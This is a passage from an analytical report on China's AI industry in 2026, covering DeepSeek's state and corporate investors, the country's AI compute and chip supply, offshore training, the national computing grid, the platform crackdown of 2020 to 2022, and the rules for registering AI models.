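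DeepSeek's registered capital rose by slightly more than the partnership's holding, so a small block of shares, about 0.16 per cent of the company, went to another buyer. At the round's price, those shares would cost about 980 million yuan. The National AI Fund is the most likely buyer, because it already held shares directly and BGR puts its contribution to the second round at about $150 million, which is nearly the same amount. However, BGR may have confused the two rounds, and accounts of the filing do not name the buyer. Even with these shares, the fund would own less than half of one per cent of DeepSeek.

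The range of DeepSeek's investors could support the merger forecast, because a government that wanted to build a national project around one laboratory might well start with a similar group. etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's shareholders now cover almost the whole computing industry, from electricity and chips to devices and applications. They include the memory maker ChangXin and a fund linked to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer.

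Commercial motives explain the investment at least as well. A telecom operator can rent out data centres, a memory maker can sell chips, and a phone company can use the model. These companies are free to do the same business with Moonshot or Zhipu. Two of the main competitors, Alibaba and ByteDance, are not among the investors named in the press, though Alibaba was in talks in April. Tencent has invested, but it still develops its own models.

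### Who pays for the other firms

Like Tencent, other large platform companies often own parts of the start-ups they compete with. Tencent's 20 billion yuan over two rounds should have bought about 4 per cent of DeepSeek, roughly as much as all the identified state investors together. Alibaba had earlier taken stakes in Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and two other start-ups. Such holdings give a platform company a share of the profits if a start-up's model beats its own, and perhaps a customer for its cloud service. They also create ownership ties across the industry that have little to do with the state.

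DeepSeek has begun to invest in other companies. It bought 2 per cent of the robot maker Unitree and agreed to lead a funding round for Winverse AI, a robotics start-up, The Standard reports. These deals are small, and neither company makes a rival language model.

Zhipu and MiniMax have raised money from the public by listing in Hong Kong. In mid-June 2026 Zhipu had a market value of $95 billion and MiniMax $17.7 billion, according to Jiang. Private investors valued DeepSeek at $59.2 billion and Moonshot at $30 billion. Zhipu was worth considerably more than DeepSeek, the most famous of the four abroad. These valuations can change quickly. Moonshot's had been $10 billion in January, and MiniMax's shares collapsed and partly recovered later in the year.

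A public listing complicates a forced merger, because a listed company has to announce major transactions and deal with many shareholders. Regulators can also use listings as leverage. DeepSeek is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, possibly in 2027, which requires official approval. CITIC Securities is helping with the preparations and is also one of DeepSeek's new state-backed investors.

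Local governments invest in AI companies largely for local reasons. In March 2025 a state-backed fund from Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, joined a funding round of more than 1 billion yuan for Beijing-based Zhipu, according to HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*, which cites Reuters. Zhipu said it would use the money to improve its GLM models and serve businesses in Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou. Three months earlier it had raised 3 billion yuan from investors including a state-backed company in Zhongguancun, a technology district of Beijing, so it had state-backed investors from both cities.

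Many of these investments come through government guidance funds, in which a central or local government puts up some of the capital to attract the rest from private investors, state companies or banks. In March 2025 China's planning commission announced a national guidance fund for advanced technology, including AI, that should bring in $138 billion, according to Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*. The money is difficult to trace. For *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, researchers at SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre, had to follow 1,863 government funds through 6,514 intermediate funds before they could link most of the investment to particular companies.

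PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment, found government-linked investors in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to Lazarus. Crowdfund Insider's *China’s AI Venture Market Continues to Consolidate around Key Sectors* reports the same 2025 count. PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (2026) puts the total number of AI deals that year at just over 1,000, so government-linked investors took part in about one in seven.

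*How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021, according to the Chinese data company Zerone. Zerone's figure covers every industry and measures where funds get their money, while PitchBook's count covers AI and depends on which investors it recognises as government-linked in each deal. If a private fund invests a city's money, Zerone could count it as state capital while PitchBook misses it.

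Neither figure measures the state's stake in the leading model developers. The state also favours chips and other hardware over models when it invests, according to PitchBook. A PitchBook analyst told Lazarus that the government knows it cannot match Nvidia or the leading AI companies directly and so invests where its capital can most readily be used.

DeepSeek's two funding rounds totalled about $23 billion, more than twice the value of all Chinese AI venture deals in 2025. A few large private investments can therefore change the pattern of ownership more than many small state investments.

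Foreign investors matter much less than they did. They accounted for 7.1 per cent of the value of Chinese AI deals in 2025 and took part in fewer than 3 per cent of them, according to Crowdfund Insider. The US government has barred American investors from many such deals since January 2025, and Beijing now wants American investment in some of the leading firms to require its approval. These restrictions leave start-ups with fewer alternatives to state funding.

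The state has invested in competing firms, including DeepSeek and Zhipu. Lazarus also describes state-backed investors in the January rounds of Moonshot and StepFun, though her account of DeepSeek is a reason for caution. A government set on one champion would have little reason to fund that champion's rivals. These stakes look more like a portfolio, which does well as long as one of the firms succeeds. They could make a future merger slightly easier, since the state would have a board seat or a contact at more than one of the firms, but small minority stakes wouldn't let it force the deal.

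### How a small stake can carry control

Chinese regulators use special management shares, often called golden shares, to gain much more say in internet companies than a small stake normally gives. A state investor buys a very small stake, usually in the subsidiary that holds the company's licences rather than the parent. The subsidiary's constitution gives the investor a board seat and a veto over certain decisions, typically ones about content. In 2021, for example, state investors including a fund backed by the internet regulator bought 1 per cent of one of ByteDance's Chinese subsidiaries and named one of its three directors.

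Such a share is well suited to censorship. A director with a veto can stop an app from publishing something or block its choice of chief editor. Deciding which model a laboratory trains next would take much broader rights and considerable technical knowledge.

The known terms of DeepSeek's funding do not include a special management share. But the National AI Fund's agreement with the company is not public, and the fund could have veto rights as well as votes, despite its tiny stake. If DeepSeek lists in Shanghai, its prospectus should reveal much more about these terms.

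The Party can also influence a company without owning any of it. Party rules call for a cell wherever at least three Party members work. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the committee has a weaker formal role and mostly organises members and promotes official policy, though a founder who wants to stay on good terms with the government may still listen to it carefully. Nearly every large Chinese company has such a committee, so its presence is little help in judging whether one AI developer is closer to the state than another.

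In the best research on state shareholders in AI companies, Cheng and Lim find that the state usually influences strategy through board seats and preferred shares, which carry special rights that ordinary shares lack. Founders and their managers still run the business day to day, and the board keeps its formal powers. Most of the companies they studied, including Baidu, Tencent, iFlytek and Yitu, were on the science ministry's national team, so the findings may not apply fully to younger developers. DeepSeek has given its state investors fewer rights than this pattern suggests, at least in the partnership, where they have no votes and are not expected to get board seats.

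Dependence on future funding may matter more than any of these rights. Training costs keep rising, and most of the capital in Chinese private equity now comes from state-affiliated investors. A start-up with a year's cash left has good reason not to offend the people who will decide on its next round, even if they have no vote today. DeepSeek is less exposed than most because its second round attracted more money than it had first asked for. A company with a weak model and a falling share price would find it much harder to refuse such investors.

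State funding makes it harder for firms to do business abroad, which gives them a reason to limit it. A foreign bank might accept a cheap Chinese model from a private company but reject the same model if the Chinese government owned part of the developer. US officials could also cite the government's stake when deciding whether to impose sanctions. The risk is smaller for open-weight models that customers run on their own machines, though governments can ban those too.

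It is uncertain how much this influenced DeepSeek. Press accounts say it kept investment separate from voting power to protect the independence of its research, and it applied the rule to Tencent as well as to China Mobile. It had enough willing investors to turn the state away in the second round, but it still took more than 20 billion yuan of state money. Liang evidently saw some advantage in having state shareholders, or some danger in refusing them, as long as they could not outvote him.

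## Who controls the chips, data centres and data

DeepSeek's founder can outvote all his investors, but his company still needs chips, and the Chinese state has a say in which chip designers get scarce factory capacity. State-owned telecom operators also build many of the country's data centres. But private companies choose and pay for most of the chips behind the leading models. They also rent perhaps a third of China's compute abroad, where Chinese officials cannot reassign it.

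### How much compute China has

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Google alone owned about 25 per cent. The figure for China leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate that about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72 per cent in the United States.

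ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a more detailed breakdown of China's chips up to about the end of 2025. They total 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 14 per cent of the world's compute.

| Source of the compute | Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and its US rival AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
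| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Smuggling and foreign rental are the hardest to check, and they make up half the total. A second ChinaTalk writer worked backwards from the compute that Chinese models would need and also arrived at about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure has the right order of magnitude. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is higher, at 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

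AI 2027's forecast of 3 million for mid-2026 was therefore close to ChinaTalk's total. But only about 1.8 million of that was inside China, where the government could most easily pool it. Huawei's expected output would raise the domestic figure to about 2.7 million by the end of 2026, not counting other suppliers.

The Chinese government's own figure for the country's total computing capacity was 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year (Wu, 2026, *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition*). An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision and twice as many at 8-bit, so the official total equals about 2.2 million H100s if officials used 16-bit precision, or 1.1 million if they used 8-bit. Both numbers fit ChinaTalk's estimate reasonably well.

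### What the platforms and the state spend

No public estimate divides these chips among ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and the telecom operators. Epoch AI groups all Chinese customers together, and its *AI Chip Owners* warns that this does not mean the Chinese government owns the chips. AI 2027's compute supplement estimated that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had 9 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024. That looks too high compared with an estimate of 5 per cent for all Chinese companies a year later, though smuggling and a decline in China's share could explain some of the gap.

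Cloud sales are a rough guide to who controls China's chips and data centres. Alibaba had 36 per cent of mainland China's cloud market in the third quarter of 2025, Huawei 16 per cent and Tencent 9 per cent, according to Omdia's *Mainland China's cloud infrastructure market accelerates to 24% growth in Q3 2025*. These shares cover ordinary storage and computing as well as AI, and they leave out the chips that companies use for their own apps, including ByteDance's large stock.

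Capital spending is a better guide to who is adding compute. In the third quarter of 2026 Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan, 60 per cent more than a year earlier, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars, Anxieties about Profit Payback*. Tencent spent 81.4 billion, more than in the whole of 2025. Tencent also pays in advance for compute from other companies. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports that its free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan but would have been plus 16.9 billion without these prepayments, which must therefore have totalled about 86 billion.

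ByteDance is probably the biggest spender, but it is a private company and the figures come from leaks. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* relays a report that it plans to spend more than 200 billion yuan in 2026. The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026) cites one person familiar with the plans, who put the figure at 400 to 500 billion yuan. ByteDance can revise its budget every quarter, so neither number is firm. Much of the money would come from its 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion, so it does not need the state to fund its data centres.

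ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus Explained* cites 2024 figures from the Chinese magazine Caijing, which projected that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would together make more than 130 billion yuan in capital investments. China Mobile and China Telecom planned to invest 84.5 billion, and local governments and state-owned enterprises put at least 27.5 billion into computing centres in the first ten months. The state total of 112 billion was nearly as much as the three companies' total. But Caijing left out ByteDance, and its count for local governments was very incomplete, so the true figures on both sides were higher.

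The platform companies have since increased their spending sharply. Alibaba and Tencent spent about 132 billion yuan in a single quarter of 2026, slightly more than Caijing projected for them and Baidu in all of 2024. State spending has grown as well, but the evidence is patchier. Wu counts 158 data-centre projects with winning bids above 100 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, worth over 113 billion yuan. Telecom operators accounted for more than half of these large tenders. On these figures, the platforms appear to outspend the state, but the comparison isn't conclusive because the tenders may omit chips that the operators buy separately.

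Investment in AI computing centres reached 728.8 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2026, but only 13.6 per cent of the projects were in operation, and 71.6 per cent were still in planning or preparation. Much of this capacity was therefore not yet available for the government to pool, even if it had wanted to.

Start-ups can't spend on this scale. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. A start-up such as Moonshot therefore has to rent much of its compute, and may rent it from a company that sells a competing model.

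### From the factory to the laboratory

Companies such as Huawei and Cambricon design AI chips. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the circuits on silicon wafers, and a packaging plant then joins the processor to memory chips. Most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly.

Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of the compute that Nvidia will produce. About half of Huawei's chips use a slower kind of memory because high-bandwidth memory is scarce. Another 430,000 depend on a stockpile of Samsung memory and on parts that Huawei smuggled in during 2025. Epoch AI assumes that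 the stockpile runs out in 2026, after which Huawei will depend mostly on Chinese memory makers.

The state has its most direct influence over chip manufacturing. Paul Triolo, who visited the Shanghai AI conference in July for Asia Society, expects SMIC to expand its most advanced production in Shanghai, with the government working alongside SMIC, Huawei and other designers to allocate the capacity. This allocation is the closest thing to central rationing in the industry. A designer with no other foundry could have no chips to sell if it lost its place at SMIC. Triolo doesn't identify the agency involved, the criteria or any designer's share, so it is hard to say whether officials impose a decision or settle disputes between companies.

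Officials may have had a lot of chipmaking capacity to allocate. In an older forecast, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and estimated that a large increase in Huawei's AI chip production would need at most 20,000. Officials could in principle give Huawei much more. But the extra processors would sit in storage without enough memory chips, so even giving Huawei all of that capacity would not quickly produce a giant cluster.

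Once the chips are made, companies appear to buy them through ordinary commercial orders. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Nobody has published evidence of an official chip quota for each laboratory.

The three companies' chip plans for 2027 also differ, which suggests that they make their own decisions. The Standard's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who say that Tencent may buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, while keeping Huawei as its largest Chinese supplier. Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head, its own chip unit, and ByteDance to spend more on chips it designs itself and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

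Supply is short, so Huawei has some power over which customers wait. Triolo expects the first users of its Atlas 950, a system that links up to 8,192 chips, to be Huawei's own model team, state-backed clouds, telecom operators and other state-owned enterprises. These users could come first without a government instruction, because state-linked customers are under more pressure to buy Chinese equipment and independent laboratories with dependable access to Nvidia chips have less reason to try an unproven system.

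Yu describes that pressure as a mix of procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance that steers state-linked clouds and data centres away from Nvidia and guarantees Chinese chipmakers some demand. The effect on private companies is weaker. ByteDance is buying more Chinese chips partly to satisfy Beijing, but Tencent had still planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. Tencent began to consider moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers only when new US restrictions threatened its access. Those restrictions seem to have influenced the company more than Beijing's guidance did.

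Nvidia had 55 per cent of China's AI server market in 2025 and Chinese chip companies had 41 per cent, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*. Nvidia's legal sales in China then all but stopped. Shipments of its H200 chip were held up awaiting approval in spring 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). In November, Nvidia forecast no data-centre computing revenue from China for the next quarter, according to Chen's *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026). Most of the new chips that reached data centres in China in 2026 therefore probably came from Huawei and its Chinese rivals, though an unknown number of others were smuggled in.

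### Huawei and its rivals

Huawei is the closest to a single champion in Chinese AI, and its lead in chips is much larger than any laboratory's lead in models. By ChinaTalk's count, it had supplied 1.25 million AI chips, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, or 77 per cent of all Chinese-made AI compute. T-Head had 8 per cent, Cambricon 5, Hygon 3 and Baidu's Kunlunxin 3. Another five companies shared the remaining 4 per cent.

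Huawei's exact share of Chinese-made compute depends on how good its chips are. ChinaTalk values its Ascend 910C at about 0.77 of an H100, while AI 2027 used 0.4. With the lower value, Huawei's share falls to about 69 per cent, still more than twice that of all its rivals combined.

These conversions use theoretical peak speed, and real performance is often worse. The strongest version of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that about four Ascend chips do the work of one of Nvidia's more recent Blackwell chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* calculates that it takes about three Ascend 910Cs or five Ascend 950s, and finds his estimate broadly right. Huawei's chips are more competitive at answering users' requests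 than at training models, because answering requests often depends more on moving data in and out of memory than on calculation speed.

Huawei also sells cloud computing, writes the software that runs on its chips and develops its own models, called Pangu. Few, if any, companies would be better suited to running a national computing project for the government. But Alibaba and Baidu also combine chips, a cloud service and AI models, so they are Huawei's competitors as well as its customers or potential customers. Laboratories that compete with Huawei have good reason to look for a second supplier if they buy its chips.

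The state has helped those second suppliers to survive. Tom's Hardware's *China's GPU cloud consolidates around Baidu and Huawei* reports that Chinese regulators have sped up stock market listings for technology companies, and that AI chip designers have been among the main beneficiaries. Moore Threads and MetaX listed at very high valuations despite tiny market shares. By ChinaTalk's count, each had shipped only about 25,000 chips. Beijing probably does not want Huawei to be the only supplier, since it has helped Huawei's competitors to raise money.

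SenseTime's release of SenseNova Loop-9B on 17 November 2026 is another sign of a divided market. Chen reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon, Kunlunxin, Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX, had the model working on their chips by the day it came out. Each chipmaker had to adapt the model's basic calculations, its use of memory and the way it splits work between processors. Customers can now run the model without committing to Huawei.

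This is good evidence that several suppliers want the business, but weaker evidence that they could replace Huawei. The "9B" in the name presumably stands for 9 billion parameters, less than a three-hundredth of the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A chip that runs such a small model well may be useless for training a very large one, which needs thousands of processors to exchange data constantly. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, also warns that Chinese chipmakers' software is relatively closed, which makes it expensive for customers to move models from one make to another. Officials who wanted to combine the country's chips would face the same problem.

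### Training outside China

Much of the training for China's leading models happens outside China. According to Asia Society, Chinese laboratories still rely largely on Blackwell-class chips, which they access through offshore partners. eWeek cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba trained Qwen and ByteDance trained Doubao on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Moonshot has allegedly used Blackwell chips in the region too.

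Foreign companies buy chips, keep them outside China and rent them to Chinese developers, whose engineers send in their programs and data over the internet and retrieve the finished model. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of foreign rental is a site in Johor, Malaysia, where the US company Oracle supplies ByteDance. Some Chinese companies also build data centres abroad themselves. The Decoder describes a $25 billion ByteDance project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland.

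Distance from China seems to matter little for a large training run that happens entirely at one foreign site, although ChinaTalk doubts that this capacity is useful for such runs because signals take time to travel between China and the site. The chips exchange data with each other at very high speed, while the engineers in China only need to give instructions and check progress. Distance would be a serious obstacle if a developer split one run between Johor and Beijing. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad could also limit what a company can train offshore.

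A domestic pooling scheme would have trouble including these machines. Beijing could order ByteDance to let another laboratory use the capacity it rents, but Oracle could refuse to serve the new user, or the US government could forbid Oracle from doing so. China also could not move the chips home without breaking US export rules. The building's owner and its government could cut off access or inspect the site, which would be a problem for a secret national project.

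The US Commerce Department's rule of 19 November 2026 targeted this workaround. According to Chen, it requires licences for certain transfers of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in mainland China or Macau. The rule therefore controls which data centres can get the chips. Its effect on machines already running is less clear, and Chinese companies are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces it.

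Start-ups are already affected. Zhipu's releases are late, and Moonshot has warned that without overseas compute, its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of every six months, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Larger companies have more alternatives but are also affected. Chinese cloud providers' total AI investment will probably slow, according to three of Reuters' sources, partly because domestic factories can't make enough chips for them to buy.

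The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders and is generally steering them towards older processes. These designers will need SMIC more, so the officials who help allocate its capacity will have more influence over them. If laboratories also move their training back to China, Washington's rule will have brought more compute within Beijing's control.

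Chinese AI developers seem to want a choice of chip suppliers. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* examined vacancies at six developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and found that the companies still rely on Nvidia while exploring Chinese alternatives. Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move less demanding work to Huawei's chips first and keep their biggest training runs on Nvidia for as long as they can.

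### The national computing grid

In July 2026, officials and engineers presented a plan to connect China's computing centres into a national grid that would work like a public utility. The grid would mainly be a way to find and share spare capacity, rather than the start of a merged project.

Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, has set out three stages for the national computing grid (Cheng, 2026, *National computing grid to become 'public utility'*). In the first, the grid's operators are entering the country's computing resources in a single database that updates in real time, and about 70 per cent are already in it. Over the next five years, the grid should begin to coordinate tasks among selected participants, either within one company or between companies that cooperate, but the public won't have access yet. Eventually, users would submit a task without knowing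 which centre would run it, but Gao thinks this could take one or two decades.

The database alone doesn't give anyone control over the machines. An official could use it to find idle chips at a centre in Gansu, but would still need the owner's agreement, or the power to compel it, before giving them to DeepSeek. The database would help a government that later decided to pool compute, because a ministry can't easily requisition chips without knowing where they are.

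The grid builds on East Data West Computing, a programme China launched in 2022 to serve customers in the crowded east from data centres in western and inland provinces such as Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou, where land and electricity are cheap. The programme has eight national hubs. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) found that China had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large or very large data centres in 2023. The state helped decide where these centres would go, but many of them belong to different owners and do ordinary computing.

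Sharing spare capacity is much easier than training one large model because many tasks don't require the machines to exchange data. If a million people ask a chatbot questions, one centre can handle half of them and another the rest. But when a single model is being trained, each group of chips works on its own portion of the data, and then all the groups combine their results and update the model before starting the next step.

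Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each group of chips has to send two bytes per parameter after each training step. That is 2 trillion bytes, or 16 trillion bits, which would take 160 seconds to send over a connection between two cities that carries 100 billion bits a second. If the calculation itself took 10 seconds, the chips would spend 94 per cent of their time waiting. Inside a data centre, the wait is far shorter because thousands of connections work in parallel. Engineers can reduce the problem by combining results less often or compressing them, but a grid of scattered centres with different chips would still be a poor substitute for one large site.

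China may also have less spare capacity than the national total suggests. Chen reports that the country's AI services processed about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December 2025. Tencent says its WorkBuddy product alone now processes over 100 trillion a day. If the government took chips that were serving paying customers and used them for a training run, it would interrupt a business.

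### Does anything resemble the CDZ?

No publicly known site in China is close to the fictional CDZ in size. For comparison, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s in August 2026 and used 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which tracks the site with satellite images. Epoch AI expected another building to raise the total to the equivalent of 104,000 H100s by late December, and projects 141,000 in early 2028.

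That makes Horinger about 7 per cent as large as the world's biggest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and about 4 per cent as large as the CDZ in AI 2027's scenario for February 2027. It is also small within China, equal to less than 5 per cent even of the country's domestic compute at the end of 2025, before most of Horinger was running.

Horinger is more like the CDZ in that one company dominates, since Huawei owns the AI chips there. However, Huawei has a cloud business and can rent chips to many customers, and Epoch AI does not identify the site's users. Epoch AI inferred which buildings were running from the blur of cooling fans and the cars parked outside. There is no sign that competing laboratories have moved their researchers to Horinger, and Epoch AI's description does not mention housing for researchers or special isolation from outside networks.

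Zhipu says it ran GLM-5.3-Flash entirely on another large domestic cluster, of 100,000 Chinese-made chips, during a trial before the model's release. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, these would equal 13,000 to 77,000 H100s, depending on the make. Zhipu used the chips to answer requests, so they didn't have to work together as they would in a large training run.

This comparison could miss some chips, because a military or intelligence site might not disclose its chips and smuggled ones are hard to trace. But a site with 2 million H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal. At Horinger's ratio of power to compute, it would need about 4,200 megawatts, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors, and cooling equipment that satellites could see.

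### The National Data Group

The state has more direct control over some kinds of data than over chips. Hospitals, schools and government offices hold records that private companies can use only with official permission. At the Shanghai conference, one firm told Asia Society's Alvin Wang Graylin that it had free access to data on about 300 million patients a year, covering more than 4,000 types of test and complete medical records. By granting such access, an official can give one health-AI company a large advantage over another.

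The government founded China National Data Group, a state-owned enterprise, in October 2026 to make more of this data available. The News International reports that the group will combine national data resources, make it easier for regions and industries to share data, and help create a unified national market. The major state telecom operators and power utilities back the group. They have detailed records of how people communicate and use electricity, and the networks and power supplies that data centres need.

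The company is supposed to develop and sell data resources, so it would normally have several customers, even though its name makes it sound like a data counterpart to the CDZ. It could still favour one AI developer by offering better terms or earlier access. No such preference has come to light, but the company is too new to have much of a record.

The government also has not announced that the group can take data from private companies or assign chips to laboratories. That is a big gap if the aim is to build a better language model. Patient records and electricity readings are valuable for medical and industrial software, but they would do less to improve a model's coding or reasoning. To improve those skills, developers want good text, code and examples of difficult tasks, much of which private companies keep to themselves.

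## What the government can order AI firms to do

DeepSeek's founder has enough votes to block a merger, but that may not protect him from government intervention. Jack Ma controlled more than half the votes at Ant Group, the payments company linked to Alibaba, when he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Ten days later, on 3 November, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing, two days before trading was due to start. Ant had expected to raise at least $34 billion, a world record. It then had to reorganise its lending business under closer supervision, and in January 2023 it announced that Ma's share of the votes would fall to about 6 per cent.

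People who think that China's AI firms are independent only until Beijing decides otherwise often point to this episode.

### The platform campaign of 2020 to 2022

Ant's listing was the first big case in a campaign against internet companies. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba for forcing merchants to sell only on its sites, and that October it fined the delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan for similar conduct. The internet regulator, the CAC, began a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its New York listing and ordered Chinese app stores to remove its app. Didi later left the New York exchange, and the CAC fined it 8 billion yuan in July 2022.

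These officials were not trying to combine firms. In July 2021 the market regulator stopped Tencent from merging Huya and DouYu, the two largest game-streaming sites, because the new company would have dominated the market. It also made Tencent give up exclusive music rights. Two months later the industry ministry told the platforms to stop blocking links to each other's services. Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan remained separate companies under their own managers after the campaign. The tutoring industry fared much worse, because the government banned companies from teaching school subjects for profit, but it didn't take over those companies either.

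The leadership eased its pressure on platform companies once the economy weakened. In April 2022 the Politburo promised to support their healthy development, and in July 2023 regulators more or less closed the Ant case with a fine of 7.1 billion yuan.

The campaign is very good evidence that officials can stop a large private firm from doing almost anything, at short notice and with little chance of a successful appeal. It is much weaker evidence that they could run such a firm, since they didn't try. AI researchers still remember it. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a July 2026 podcast discussion, Lily Ottinger, who had toured several Chinese laboratories, imagined developers asking whether they would be next after Ma. She thought Xi's speech that month praising open source might have been meant partly to reassure them.

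### Model registration

The government's routine power over AI models comes from rules on generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that are open to the public in mainland China and could influence public opinion, which in practice includes any general chatbot. Providers must register these services through a four-step process.

1. The developer tests its own model and writes a security assessment. The file also covers where the training data came from, how staff labelled it, which keywords the service blocks and which questions the developer used in its tests.
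2. The developer submits the file to the CAC's provincial office, along with accounts that let officials try the model. They check the documents and put their own questions to it.
3. The provincial office passes the application to the CAC in Beijing, which can test the model again or ask for changes.
4. If the CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list and gives it a registration number.

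A company that builds a service on somebody else's registered model goes through a shorter local procedure.

A technical document from February 2024 sets the pass marks. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Staff must check the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 by hand, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those that it should answer. The limit on refusals prevents a developer from satisfying the censors with a chatbot that is useless to the public because it refuses every question about Chinese politics. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept the same basic approach.

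Eight of the 31 risks concern "core socialist values", including content that might undermine the political system or national unity. Nine concern discrimination, and the others include commercial misconduct, privacy and accuracy. The 2024 document mentions models that might deceive people or help them make weapons, but only as a general reminder, and it sets no test for these risks.

This emphasis reflects the CAC's main job of policing what people can read and say online. Asia Society found in July 2026 that contacts close to the regulators still understood AI "safety" as security and control of information, and paid little attention to chemical or biological weapons. A model could therefore pass every test and still be very good at breaking into computer systems. The rules also apply much more clearly to a chatbot in China than to model weights posted on a foreign website.

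### What officials know before a release

Two ChinaTalk writers disagreed about whether anyone in the government would find out before release that a laboratory had trained a model far more dangerous than its predecessors. Aqib Zakaria thinks the regulators don't check for skills in cyberattacks or biology, so they would know only if the laboratory told them, and they would then have to believe it. Irene Zhang accepts that the formal tests leave these skills out, but she thinks the CAC is probably in close contact with the laboratories, and she doubts that officials have no idea what a model can do before its release.

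Neither has direct evidence, since Zakaria relies on what the tests cover and Zhang on what she has heard about how the system works in practice. Both could be partly right. An official who talks to a laboratory every week would surely know that a big release was coming, but might have no good way to judge how dangerous it was. This is more worrying given Ottinger's impression from talking to researchers, who told her, in effect, that they would make their models only as safe as the law required because they were short of compute.

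How far the state could direct research also depends on when officials learn what a model can do. If they find out at the same time as everyone else, they can't take it over or hold it back for government use.

### The controls of 2026

In 2026 the government became much more interested in what leaves the country. The table shows how far each measure had progressed by early December.

| Measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
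|---|---|---|
| Order to cancel Meta's purchase of Manus | April | Carried out |
| Travel limits for some technology experts | After April | Reportedly in effect, scope unclear |
| Tighter limits on who can invest in AI start-ups | July | Discussed with firms |
| Export licences for the most capable models | Talks by July, draft on 16 October | Consultation closed, no final version |
| Registration before export of listed AI technology | 16 October | In force |
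| Export licences for some legged robots | 30 November | Final, in force from 29 December |
| Wider checks on Chinese investment abroad | 1 December | In force |

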